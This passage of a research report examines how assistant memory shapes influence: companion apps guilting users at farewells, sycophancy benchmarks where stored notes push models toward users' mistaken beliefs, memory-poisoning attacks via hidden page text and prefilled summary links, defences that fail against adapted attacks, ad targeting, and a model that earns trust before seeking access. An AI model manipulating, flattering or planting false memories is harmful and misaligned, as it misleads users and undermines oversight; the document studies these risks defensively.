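Some of the apps also try to stop people leaving. De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 farewells across six popular apps. In more than a third, the companion replied with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, these replies increased people's activity in the app after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

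Appeals such as "You're leaving already?" do not need memory. A companion can say this to any user who has just said goodbye, and the experiments produced their effects without months of shared history. The appeals work better when the user senses that the companion has feelings. Fang and colleagues cite research on Replika, a companion app, which found that emotionally dependent users often see the chatbot as having needs they must meet.

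Memory could make the same appeal more personal. A companion might say, "You told me Sunday evenings are the worst, so why go now?" An appeal that uses something the person confided would probably be harder to dismiss than a generic one, but the experiments on farewells do not show how much harder.

### The allegations in Raine v. OpenAI

The claim that memory deepens attachment also appears in a lawsuit. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the April suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o, the model he used, to foster psychological dependency through features including a persistent memory that "stockpiled intimate personal details", humanlike expressions of empathy, sycophancy and round-the-clock availability.

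OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It argued that his use of ChatGPT broke its terms of use, that he had been at risk long before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. No court had yet ruled on the claims.

A court could find that ChatGPT contributed to the death without deciding how much of that was due to its memory. The complaint describes the features as working together, and a single long conversation can build intimacy without any saved notes.

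### Earned trust and exploited attachment

Continuity is much of what people value in many services. A tutor who remembers that a pupil keeps dividing by the wrong number can start there next week. A patient with a long illness may find it exhausting to explain everything again to each new doctor. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on mental health support, cites Zaman and Hoque's finding that chatbots accumulated context that could improve health advice, particularly for women in places with weak public health systems and long waits.

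One participant told PAIR that they always went straight home after work and then felt inactive. When they later started going to a café instead, PAIR remembered the old routine, noticed the change and encouraged it. The participant appreciated this and would have had a reason to trust PAIR more.

Trust is earned when it follows from how good the help is. One way to check is to give people both good and bad advice and compare how often they take each:

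discernment = P(accept | good advice) − P(accept | bad advice)

Suppose that without memory, people accept 60% of an assistant's good advice and 30% of its bad advice. Their discernment is the difference, 30 points. If memory raises acceptance of good advice to 75% and leaves acceptance of bad advice unchanged, people trust the assistant more and are better at judging when to trust it. If memory raises both rates by 15 points, people are more compliant but no more discerning, because the difference is still 30 points.

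Akbulut and colleagues' exploratory test with household items looks more like the first case, since memory made participants more likely to accept suggestions only when they were plausible. But people can spot an impossible use for a household item more easily than bad advice about a job or a marriage.

An assistant can give sound advice and still use a person's attachment to keep them talking. A tester could also look at what happens when a user wants to leave, cut down or ask someone else. The tester would have the user say "I think I'll talk to my sister about this instead", once with the memory store available and once with it empty. Using the store to suggest what to tell the sister is helpful, but replying that the sister has never understood the user as well as the assistant does is exploiting what the user confided.

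One PAIR user said that its replies validated what he wanted to hear at the time, but he later questioned the behaviour it had affirmed. Ratings taken straight after a conversation would miss such doubts, so researchers should ask users again weeks later.

None of these checks can guarantee that a model will stay safe to trust, because a misaligned model could earn trust through months of good work and then ask for access it should not have.

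## How stored beliefs make assistants agree with users

Memory can influence a user even when nobody is trying to persuade her. For example, she might state a mistaken belief in one session and the assistant might object, but memory saves the belief without the objection. When she later asks about the same subject, the saved belief biases the answer towards what she already thought. This is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

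### From a remark to a wrong answer

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows each step. A simulated user who analyses dietary studies claims that vegetarians and meat-eaters smoke about equally, so a comparison of their health can ignore smoking. The assistant replies that smoking often differs between the groups and can strongly affect the results. The user concedes at one point, "I agree that smoking is an important factor to consider", but keeps returning to diet.

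Mem0, a commercial memory service that developers can add to chatbots, turned this exchange into one note. The note recorded that the user believes smoking habits are generally similar across dietary groups, and that differences in smoking did not significantly affect the user's own studies. It left out the assistant's objection and the user's concession.

The model later received this note along with an exam question about which lifestyle factors do not distort comparisons between vegetarians and meat-eaters. It had chosen the correct option without the note, but switched to the one that matched the misconception when the note was included. When the researchers replaced the note with a short summary of both sides of the conversation, the model kept the right answer.

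A model can agree with a user's mistaken view even when its memory includes the objection. Zep, another memory service, broke the same conversation into six fragments. One contained the user's view, another the claim that smoking habits can vary significantly between dietary groups, and a third the assistant's advice to account for the difference. The model still switched to the wrong answer, perhaps because separate fragments don't show which claim was a reply to which.

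### How MIST measures the effect

Bensal and colleagues built a benchmark of 598 such cases, called MIST (Memory Influence on Sycophancy Tests). They took 198 questions on graduate-level science, 200 on medicine and 200 on moral dilemmas from existing collections. For each science or medical question, a language model given the correct answer picked a plausible wrong one and invented a misconception that would lead to it. For each dilemma, the model invented a personal norm that might lead someone to choose the worse action.

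Two copies of a language model then simulated a conversation, with up to four messages each. One played a user who held on to the belief when challenged. The other played an assistant instructed to correct the user kindly and never endorse the mistake.

Human raters checked a sample of the chats for realism. Most raters found 45 of 50 science chats and 38 of 50 moral chats at least partly realistic, compared with 47 of 50 real chats between people and chatbots. The science chats were stiffer, and only 19 of the 50 were rated very realistic by at least one rater.

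The models answered each question with no context, with the full conversation in front of it, and with the notes that Mem0, Zep or a third service, MemOS, had extracted from that conversation. The main measure is strict sycophancy:

strict sycophancy = P(y = b | y₀ = c)

Here c is the correct answer, b is the wrong answer that the user's belief favours, y₀ is the model's answer without context, and y is its answer with context. The measure covers only questions that the model answers correctly without context, and it counts only switches to b.

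These are the results for GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025:

| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Full chat history | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The rates with no context are above zero because a model can give different answers to the same question.

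With the full chat history, GPT-5.2 mostly resisted the user's mistaken belief, even though the history contains everything the user said in favour of it. With Mem0's notes, its accuracy on the moral questions fell from 94.8% to 55.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The effect on science and medicine was much smaller, and the rates in these runs stayed below 4%.

Other models followed the same pattern on the moral questions. The sycophancy rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 1.6% with the chat history to 40.2% with Mem0, and Kimi K2.5's rose from 16.2% to 69.8%. All five models tested were more sycophantic with every memory service than with the chat history.

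The moral figures may overstate the problem, because some of the "wrong" answers are defensible. In one dilemma, a bully demands lunch money from everyone in a room. The answer counted as correct is that Sam stands up to him, and the sycophantic one is that Sam runs away. If a model has a note that the user prefers to avoid confrontation, advising the user to run is not obviously a mistake. The question also ends "What should the user do?", which a model could read as a request for advice that suits this user. Bensal and colleagues point out that the source collection excluded norms its contributors found controversial, but people who agree on a norm can still disagree about whether a child should face a bully.

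Even so, the wording and the answer key were the same in every condition, so they can't by themselves explain why the notes had so much more effect than the conversation they came from.

### What happens when the user gives way

Bensal and colleagues also varied how the conversation went. For the moral questions, GPT-5.2's rates of strict sycophancy were:

| Earlier conversation | Chat history | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
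|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant agrees with the user | 15.5% | 43.7% | 43.7% | 24.8% |
| Assistant objects, user persists | 5.3% | 42.1% | 31.0% | 15.7% |
| Assistant objects, user gives way | 0.9% | 6.9% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

With Mem0, whether the assistant had flattered the user or argued with them made almost no difference to its later answers. An objection in one conversation would do little to keep the assistant from agreeing with the user in a later one unless the user accepted the objection. Objections did help with Zep, whose notes kept more of what the assistant had said.

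The rate fell sharply with all three services when simulated users said plainly that they had been wrong. But many real people who lose an argument with a chatbot probably close the window without conceding, and when someone changes their mind after the conversation, the old belief stays in the assistant's memory.

The researchers then tested cases where the user was right. When GPT-5.2 had answered a science question wrongly on its own, a note of the user's correct view led it to the right answer 38% to 43% of the time, depending on the service. On moral questions, the figure was about 87% with Mem0 and MemOS. That estimate is uncertain because GPT-5.2 got only about ten of the 200 dilemmas wrong on its own.

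So notes can correct a model in the same way they mislead it. This is a reason to keep some record of what users know, but not necessarily as short notes. On science questions, the full chat history corrected GPT-5.2 as often as short notes did, about 40% of the time, and misled it less.

### Why notes do more than the conversation

A note differs from a conversation in what it contains and in how the prompt introduces it. Bensal and colleagues tested these separately by mixing the two. On moral questions, they found:

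| Text given to the model | Plain prompt | Prompt that labels the text as memories |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| The extracted notes | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Replacing the conversation with notes more than doubled sycophancy under the plain prompt. Labelling the conversation as memories, without changing its content, also raised the rate considerably. A model may treat text with that label as something it is supposed to use.

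The researchers had suspected that Mem0's notes did harm because they were so short, averaging only 47 tokens per dilemma. But when they replaced the notes with summaries of many different lengths, sycophancy did not consistently rise or fall with length, and summaries of every length led to less of it than the notes did. The content kept in memory therefore seems to matter more than the amount.

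### Real histories, profiles and harder tests

MIST used invented users, but *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used the real chat histories of 38 American students, who sent a chatbot an average of 90 everyday questions each over two weeks. A language model summarized each history into a memory profile.

The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, adapted from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong. Without any context, the models gave sycophantic answers between 30% and 73% of the time.

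Adding the memory profile raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Adding the complete conversations raised it by 12, 2 and 4 points. For these three models, as in MIST, the distilled profile had more effect than the original conversations. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either. For Llama 4 Scout, the conversations raised the rate by 25 points, while the profile had no significant effect.

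These students had probably never told the chatbot what they thought about the ten conflicts, which came from strangers. The models seem to have become more lenient towards the user in general, which is different from repeating a stored opinion about smoking. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalise that came with each profile may have mattered more than the profile's contents. Even unrelated machine-written conversations with no user details raised the rate by 5 to 15 points in three of the models.

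Agreeing with a user isn't always wrong, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts agreement as a failure only when the user's claim calls for correction or resistance. Its test set, SycoDrift, has 3,298 messages, each written to get a model to agree with a particular invented person. Across 14 models, putting a one-paragraph profile of that person just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points, while a profile of someone else made little difference. In these tests, the user states the claim in the current message, so the profile adds information about the user but doesn't supply the belief.

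The highest figures come from *PersistBench*, in which Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models between 4 and 16 notes about a user, followed by a question that called for an objective answer. The median model failed 97% of the sycophancy cases. This figure doesn't estimate how often assistants fail in ordinary use, because the researchers had searched automatically for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, and they counted a case as failed if any one of three answers was sycophantic. GPT-5.2, the best of the 18, failed 59% of the cases under that rule and 36% when it answered only once.

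In the control experiments, five models, including the best and the worst, failed about 30% of the time on average when the notes were removed. In a smaller test, replacing the notes with ones from unrelated cases lowered failure rates from 59–100% to 6–42%. The particular content of the notes therefore caused most of the failures.

### Why the sizes differ

| Test | What the memory contained | What counted as failure | Change with memory |
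|---|---|---|---|
| MIST, science | The user's mistaken belief | Switching from the right answer to the user's | From 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7% (GPT-5.2) |
| MIST, moral | The user's contrary norm | The same | From 5.7% to between 18.1% and 41.2% (GPT-5.2) |
| Jain and colleagues | A profile from two weeks of real chats | Not suggesting any fault | Up 16 to 45 points in three of five models |
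| SycoDrift | A profile of an invented user | Not challenging a claim that needed it | Up 7 points on average |
| *PersistBench* | Notes chosen to provoke failure | Any of three answers deferring to the user | From about 30% to between 59% and 100% |

The task probably explains the largest differences in sycophancy. The same model with the same memory service was more than ten times as sycophantic on moral questions as on science. Bensal and colleagues also tested mathematics, where GPT-5.2 switched to the user's answer at most 0.5% of the time with any memory service. If a model can work out the answer itself, a note about the user's opinion has little effect on its answer. Many of the questions people ask assistants about jobs and relationships are more like the moral questions than the mathematics.

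In SycoDrift, the profile's effect also depended on how close it was to the user's message. The profile had its full 7-point effect when it came directly before the message, but only about a 4-point effect when 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and coding conversation came in between. A memory that a product retrieves in answer to the latest message may therefore influence the reply more than the same memory at the top of a long chat.

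Models also differ a great deal. The profile in SycoDrift raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, but by only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini, a much older and smaller model. But a good result on one test doesn't carry over to another. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change in Jain and colleagues' advice test, while its successor GPT-5.2 abandoned two-fifths of its correct answers to the moral questions in MIST.

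### What the tests leave out

None of these researchers tested the memory that comes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Jain and colleagues explain that they couldn't, because the companies don't offer those features through the interfaces that programmers use. Mem0, MemOS and Zep are products, but a chatbot company has to choose to build on them. ChatGPT's background synthesis reads whole chats, so it could keep an assistant's objections or drop them as Mem0 did. OpenAI could find out by running the MIST conversations through its own system.

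All four teams also measured only what models answered, not what people came to believe. An answer that echoes a user may not influence her, since she might notice the echo or check the answer elsewhere.

Any effect on people will be hard to detect, because this kind of sycophancy probably preserves mistaken beliefs that a better answer would have corrected. Someone who was wrong in March and is still wrong in June shows no change on a questionnaire. Researchers would have to compare that person with similar people whose assistants had memory switched off to see the influence.

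The four teams also tested only single answers, so they can't show whether the process reinforces itself over time. If an assistant agrees with a user, she may state her belief more firmly next time, and the assistant may then save the firmer version to memory.

### Delusional conversations

In the most worrying cases, a chatbot supports a user's delusion. Jain and colleagues mention two cases that *The New York Times* reported in 2025. In one, a man became convinced during 300 hours of conversation with ChatGPT that he had discovered a new mathematical formula and was a real-life superhero. In the other, ChatGPT told a psychiatric patient that he could jump off a 19-storey building and fly if he believed hard enough.

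Both cases are weak evidence about memory. Jain and colleagues present them as extreme examples in which sycophancy may have affected someone, and they don't report whether saved memories played a part. They describe the first man's 300 hours as a single conversation, so the assistant would have had its history even without a memory feature. The claim that memory was to blame in the Raine case is an allegation made in the complaint.

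Memory could still plausibly make such episodes worse. Without memory, a model may well express doubt when the user mentions the superhero in a new chat, but with memory, that chat could start from a note that the user has made a major discovery.

*PersistBench* provides weak evidence of the same effect. Models failed most often, 94.9% of the time on average, when the question invited them to confirm how the user saw himself. But failure rates for the other types of case were only about three percentage points lower, and the researchers had selected all the cases to provoke failure.

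A direct test would start from real chat logs, like those used in research that Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite on characterising delusional spirals. If researchers also had the notes that the product retrieved for each message, they could resend the message with and without the notes and see whether the model was more sceptical without them. The test could also show that memory helps, for instance if a note that the user had been unwell made the model more careful.

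### Whether agreement is manipulation

It seems odd to say an assistant manipulated a user into a belief she already held. Nobody chose the belief or set out to reinforce it. A memory service that drops objections by accident isn't manipulating anyone under definitions of manipulation that require a goal.

The definition used here depends on how the influence works, so influence can meet it even if the assistant has no goal. Much agreement is harmless under this definition. When the vegetarian nurse asks for dinner ideas, an assistant that suggests vegetarian meals is respecting a real preference. The smoking question is different because the user wants to know what is true. She will probably take the answer as a second opinion, but with memory on, it is partly based on her own.

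An assistant that agrees with a user because it has stored her beliefs can mislead her about how likely she is to be right. Suppose she is 60% sure of her answer to a yes-or-no question, and an assistant with no notes about her answers such questions correctly 90% of the time. Its agreement is nine times as likely if she is right as if she is wrong, so it should raise her confidence to about 93%.

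Now suppose that memory contains her belief, and that whenever the assistant would have disagreed with her, it switches to her side with probability f. The evidence that its agreement provides is the ratio

L = [a + (1 − a)f] / [(1 − a) + af]

With f = 0.4, close to the rate for Mem0 on moral questions, L is only about 2, and agreement should raise her confidence to about 75%. With f = 1, L is 1 and the assistant's agreement gives her no evidence. She can't observe f, so she may well keep trusting the answer as if L were 9.

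The assistant has then misled her about how independent its answer is, even if no one intended it. That is a serious defect, but it is closer to a malfunction than to deliberate deception. That judgement would change if a developer learned that memories that made the assistant agreeable kept customers loyal, and left those memories unchanged for that reason.

Companies face some commercial pressure to make assistants agreeable, though it looks modest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets in which people compared chatbot answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. The margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

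### Remedies

Since the trouble in MIST began with what memory saved, Bensal and colleagues tried changing that. They tested three remedies on Mem0, the worst of the three services, and checked each one against a separate test of recall from long conversations:

| Change to Mem0 | Sycophancy, science | Sycophancy, moral | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warn the model that memories may be mistaken | 2.4% | 26.5% | 72.6% |
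| Store the assistant's side as well | 2.2% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Summarise both sides instead of extracting notes | 1.3% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Bensal and colleagues halved sycophancy without harming recall by storing the assistant's messages as well as the user's, but their method would be unacceptable in a product. They relabelled the assistant's messages as the user's so that the memory system, Mem0, would read them. The resulting notes then attributed both positions to the user. One note recorded that the user thinks John should end a relationship by text and also believes that breakups should happen in person. They present the method as a way to locate the problem and recommend a version that keeps track of who said what.

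Summaries worked best, although the moral rate was still about twice the rate with the full chat history. The researchers' version couldn't update old summaries, so after a year several might contradict each other.

Another approach is to filter which notes reach the model. Pulipaka and colleagues included only notes close enough in meaning to the question. As they raised the threshold from zero to 60%, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Asking a second model to pick the relevant notes preserved most of the useful recall but left sycophancy almost unchanged. This is to be expected, because a user's belief about smoking is highly relevant to a question about smoking, so a relevance filter will let it through.

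Better instructions can help somewhat. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automatic search to write a prompt that told models to sort memories by relevance and never to treat a user's opinions as established fact. This prompt gave a better balance than telling models to ignore memories unless strictly necessary. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving out profiles when a task calls for factual correction, which would require the product to recognise such tasks before it answers.

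A user who wants an independent answer to an important question can ask it again with memory turned off, without mentioning her own view, and compare the two replies.

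## How advertisers and outsiders can act through a user's memory

A mistaken note about smoking at least starts with something the user said. Other people can also influence her through her memory store, even if the model has no aim of its own.

Suppose the nurse from the earlier examples finds a shoe company's article about getting through long shifts. When she asks her assistant to summarise the page, hidden text in it causes the assistant to save a note that she prefers that company's shoes. In the autumn she asks which shoes to buy, and the assistant recommends the company's shoes. The company has written to her memory store without being able to read it.

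A rival company buys an advertisement instead. The chat product picks the rival's ad for her because she has a saved note about working in a hospital. The rival benefits from her saved memory without reading it or writing to it.

### Planting a false memory

Security researchers call the first company's method memory poisoning. An outsider puts text in a document, email or web page that makes an assistant save a false entry about the user. Such text can also hijack an assistant without memory, but the effect usually ends with the session, whereas a false memory can affect many later sessions.

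In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka and colleagues measured how often this works. Their attacker can alter a document the user shares with the assistant, but can't see the memory store or take part in any later conversation. They made 700 pairs, each combining a realistic document, such as a news article or a legal filing, with a false memory. In 500 pairs, the false memory was meant to change what the assistant says, for instance by inventing a preference for a brand. In the other 200, it was meant to change what the assistant does when it acts for the user, such as where it sends files.

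An attack succeeds only if the assistant saves the false memory, retrieves it in a later session and then uses it. These are the results for memories meant to change what the assistant says, in set-ups where the model writes its own notes:

| Model | Saved the false memory | Retrieved it for a related question | Used it once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% |
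| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% |

For GPT-5.5, multiplying the three rates gives

0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50

so an attack would change about half of later conversations on a related subject. The researchers' own combined estimates ranged from 41.0% to 73.9% across the models. On unrelated subjects they were at most 1%, because the assistant rarely retrieved the memory and hardly ever used it.

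A model that rarely saves false memories may still rely on the ones it has. Claude saved the fewest, but it used the ones it had more often than either GPT model did. The contrast was greater for memories meant to change the assistant's actions. Claude saved 6.5% of these and GPT-5.4 saved 97.0%, but when a related task brought one up, every model acted on it in at least 60% of cases. If an assistant has a note that its user likes files uploaded to a certain address, an attacker may be able to get those files without persuading the user of anything.

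The product built around a model also affects how often false memories are saved. GPT-5.5 saved fewer when tested in set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's. When a separate program wrote the notes, the saving rate fell for every model, to between 13.6% and 86.4%.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and each product saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. They chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so the result shows that these attacks worked on real products too, but it doesn't measure how often a new attack would succeed. Both products have since changed how they write memories.

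A language model judged whether each reply reflected the false memory, and no real users took part. The rates therefore measure how often an outsider can change an assistant's behaviour. They don't measure how often the user then buys the shoes, which depends partly on whether she finds the recommendation odd.

### Companies that plant recommendations

Ordinary businesses already try to plant recommendations in the memory of AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies, including health and finance sites and one company that sells security products.

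Most of the links were behind buttons offering an AI summary of a page. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some requests included a full sales pitch for the assistant to store. Free software makes it easy for website owners to add these buttons, and its makers advertise it as a way to get AI systems to cite a site more often.

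Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. But its count covers only links in email, so it probably misses most of the buttons on the web.

If an assistant saves a planted note, the note could have a large effect, as stored preferences for particular news outlets sometimes did in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*. The note can look just like a real preference, so the assistant may defer to an opinion the user never held.

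Microsoft also points out that many of these sites have comment sections. An assistant that treats a whole site as authoritative may therefore trust the comments strangers post there.

### How well the defences work

Pulipaka and colleagues tested several instructions that tell a model not to form memories from outside documents. One was a simple warning. They improved another through an automated search, and then let the attack adapt to it. The table shows how many of the false memories about what the assistant says each model still saved:

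| Model | Simple warning | Optimised instruction | Optimised instruction, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 1.2% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6% | 6.2% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.4% | 0.4% | 25.2% |

The optimised instruction works very well until someone designs an attack against it, and then it fails badly on some models. Neither instruction stopped the models from saving memories when users asked them to.

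Another defence marks outside text as untrusted before the model reads it. With both this and the simple warning in place, Kimi saved 3.0% under an adapted attack, but DeepSeek saved 56.4%. So developers can't assume a defence that protects one model will protect another.

Detection may help where instructions fail. Simple classifiers could detect poisoned documents from a model's internal activity, ranking them as more suspicious than clean ones in more than 95% of comparisons. A separate model that scans documents before the assistant sees them also located planted text accurately. But in some designs, a separate process writes the memories after a conversation, so a defence that operates only during the conversation may act too early to keep planted text out of them.

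Marking documents as untrusted would also probably miss the summary buttons, because their instruction arrives as the user's own message. Microsoft says its assistant, Copilot, filters known attacks, separates users' instructions from outside content, lets users see saved memories and monitors for new attack methods. Microsoft gives no figures for how much these measures help.

Microsoft advises people to check where a link leads before clicking, and to delete memories they don't recognise. But people can delete a planted memory only if the product shows it to them, and ChatGPT's memory summary can leave details out. A product could ask for confirmation before saving anything from a prompt filled in by a link, which would at least alert someone who thought she was only getting a summary.

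### Advertisements chosen with memory

Advertisers can benefit from a memory store without planting anything in it. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) records launches in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August.

Advertisers can describe the conversations or topics where their product might be relevant, and OpenAI uses these hints to match ads to chats. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system may also use memories and recent chats if the user has both memory and ad personalisation turned on. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a prompt that lets users choose between ads based on their activity and ads based mostly on the current topic.

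Users can later turn off ad personalisation altogether, or only the use of past chats and memory. In either case, they still get ads that match the current chat. But OpenAI lists ChatGPT's personalised replies among the signals it uses for personalised ads. If a saved note leads the assistant to mention the nurse's night shifts, that reply might affect which ad she gets. It is unclear whether switching off memory for ads prevents this.

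OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about health, mental health and politics. This rule about where ads appear doesn't settle whether a saved note about someone's health can help choose an ad in a different conversation.

Google says it does not use chats in the Gemini app to show ads and will tell users if this changes. In March it said that people who connected their apps to AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, would see no ads for the time being, but in October it began testing ads there.

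Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence* quotes Google as saying that it won't base ads in AI Mode directly on a person's inbox or photo library. It may instead use summaries, excerpts and inferences from them. Osmundson (2026), in *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads*, reports that the change also covers files in Google Drive. Avoiding direct use of the originals gives users little protection from influence, because an inference that someone is expecting a baby is more useful for choosing an ad than the emails behind it.

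The boundary between Gemini and AI Mode may also weaken. In November, Stein (2026) announced an option to connect the Gemini app to AI Mode in *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours*. If Google treats Gemini chats like the other connected sources, those chats could influence ads in Search, though this is an inference. Google has also said it is open to ads in the Gemini app, according to Android Authority's *Gemini's clean chat interface may not stay ad-free for long* (2026).

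Meta gives users the least choice. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use conversations with its Meta AI assistant to personalise ads and other content in most regions. It excludes some sensitive subjects, such as trade union membership. Nusca's (2025) *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* reports that users can't opt out. They can keep some accounts separate, however. If someone hasn't linked WhatsApp to her other Meta accounts, her WhatsApp chats with Meta AI won't affect her ads on Instagram.

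Naidu (2025) finds in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's policy covers the user's messages, the assistant's replies, and what other people tell Meta AI about the user. Facebook may share information from these interactions with "integrated partners". That term doesn't necessarily include advertisers, so it is unclear whether they can see the conversations.

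| Product | Do chats or memory help choose ads? | What users can turn off | What advertisers can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Free and Go | Yes, with memory and ad personalisation on | Personalisation, or only past chats and memory | Total views and clicks, but no chats or memories |
| Gemini app | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Google AI Mode | Yes, through information from connected apps | The connections to those apps | No access to the connected apps |
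| Meta AI | Yes, through chats | No opt-out, but unlinked accounts stay separate | Unclear |

ChatGPT users on the Free plan can remove ads by accepting lower usage limits. Advertisers can read messages that users send them through an ad.

### Choosing an ad and changing an answer

OpenAI says ads never influence ChatGPT's answers. The ads run on separate systems, and the chat model can't access an ad unless the user shares it. Google can place ads inside or next to an AI Mode response, but it labels them "Sponsored", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries*.

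The nurse can see from the label that someone paid for the suggestion, so she can discount it. A planted memory changes the answer itself and carries no label. OpenAI keeps ads separate from answers, so a company can't get into an answer by buying an ad, but it may be able to do so without paying by planting a memory.

Outsiders could test OpenAI's promise by setting up two accounts with the same memories, one that shows ads and one that doesn't, and asking both the same questions about products. If OpenAI is keeping its promise and the accounts use the same model, their recommendations should differ only by chance.

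Even an ad that doesn't change the assistant's answer can exploit a user's weakness. When the man saving for a flat wrote about his humiliating day, an ad system could have placed a lender's offer below a sensible reply. OpenAI's rule on mental health might have blocked the ad, depending on how its system classified the conversation.

Ad systems also come closer to recording what influences a person than any assistant memory the three companies describe. OpenAI chooses later ads based on which ones someone has hidden or engaged with. It says that hiding or clicking an ad adds nothing to ChatGPT's memory, which should keep that record away from the chat model.

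### Sustained influence without a manipulative model

When the assistant recommends the planted shoes, it is acting on the planted entry as a helpful model should act on a real preference. It could therefore pass a test of whether it tries to deceive people. The shoe company deceived the nurse by hiding an instruction and letting her take the result for independent advice. The company's influence can last as long as the entry stays in her memory store, even if the company does nothing more.

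Even if a model has no manipulative aims, users may still be manipulated through the product. To show that they are safe, the developer also has to know who can write to the memory store and how the model behaves when some entries are false.

The outsider could also be another AI model. Pulipaka and colleagues used one language model to write and revise the attack text and another to explain why earlier versions had failed. If a model with no memory of its own could share a document with a colleague, it might plant a false entry in her assistant's memory and so influence her in conversations it takes no part in. The researchers told their models to develop the attack, so the experiment is evidence that models can do this but doesn't show whether they would choose to.

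## How memory changes the argument that a model cannot manipulate

A developer who releases an assistant with memory may still want to defend it with an inability argument. For manipulation, the argument needs four premises:

1. In tests, the model's influence stays below a harmful level.
2. The tests drew out the most influence the model is capable of.
3. The deployed product adds no means of influence that the tests lacked.
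4. Repeated conversations do not add up to more than the harmful level.

Influence here includes honest argument as well as trickery. Most persuasion experiments measure a single conversation between a model and a stranger. They can show what a model did in a test, but they are much weaker evidence of how it could influence a regular user of a product with memory.

### What a persuasion test measures

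*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* set a high standard for such tests, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI models and human persuaders tried to change people's views on ten British policy questions in text chats with a median length of 14 minutes. Champion debaters, who had helped choose the questions and prepared for about eight hours, moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AI models moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

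The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, and each conversation contained about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Sending many facts quickly doesn't require memory, so this test is weak evidence of what the same model could do with a year of notes.

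Whether a shift of about 13 points is harmful depends on what the developer is worried about. The average shift across voters matters in an election, but the risk from an engineer who has permission to copy the model's weights depends on the chance that this one person agrees to do it. Among people who started out opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the human persuaders. But they only had to state their support in a survey. In another experiment, where people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to charity, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence over a control conversation. This measured real behaviour, but giving away part of a small bonus is a much less serious decision than copying the weights.

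Adding memory to a product doesn't change the developer's existing test results, but the developer must now decide whether the harmful level of manipulation applies to one conversation or to everything the assistant tells a user over a year. A limit on one conversation is much easier to test, but a bad decision harms a user no less if the assistant talks them into it over twelve conversations instead of one afternoon.

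### Whether the tests found the model's maximum

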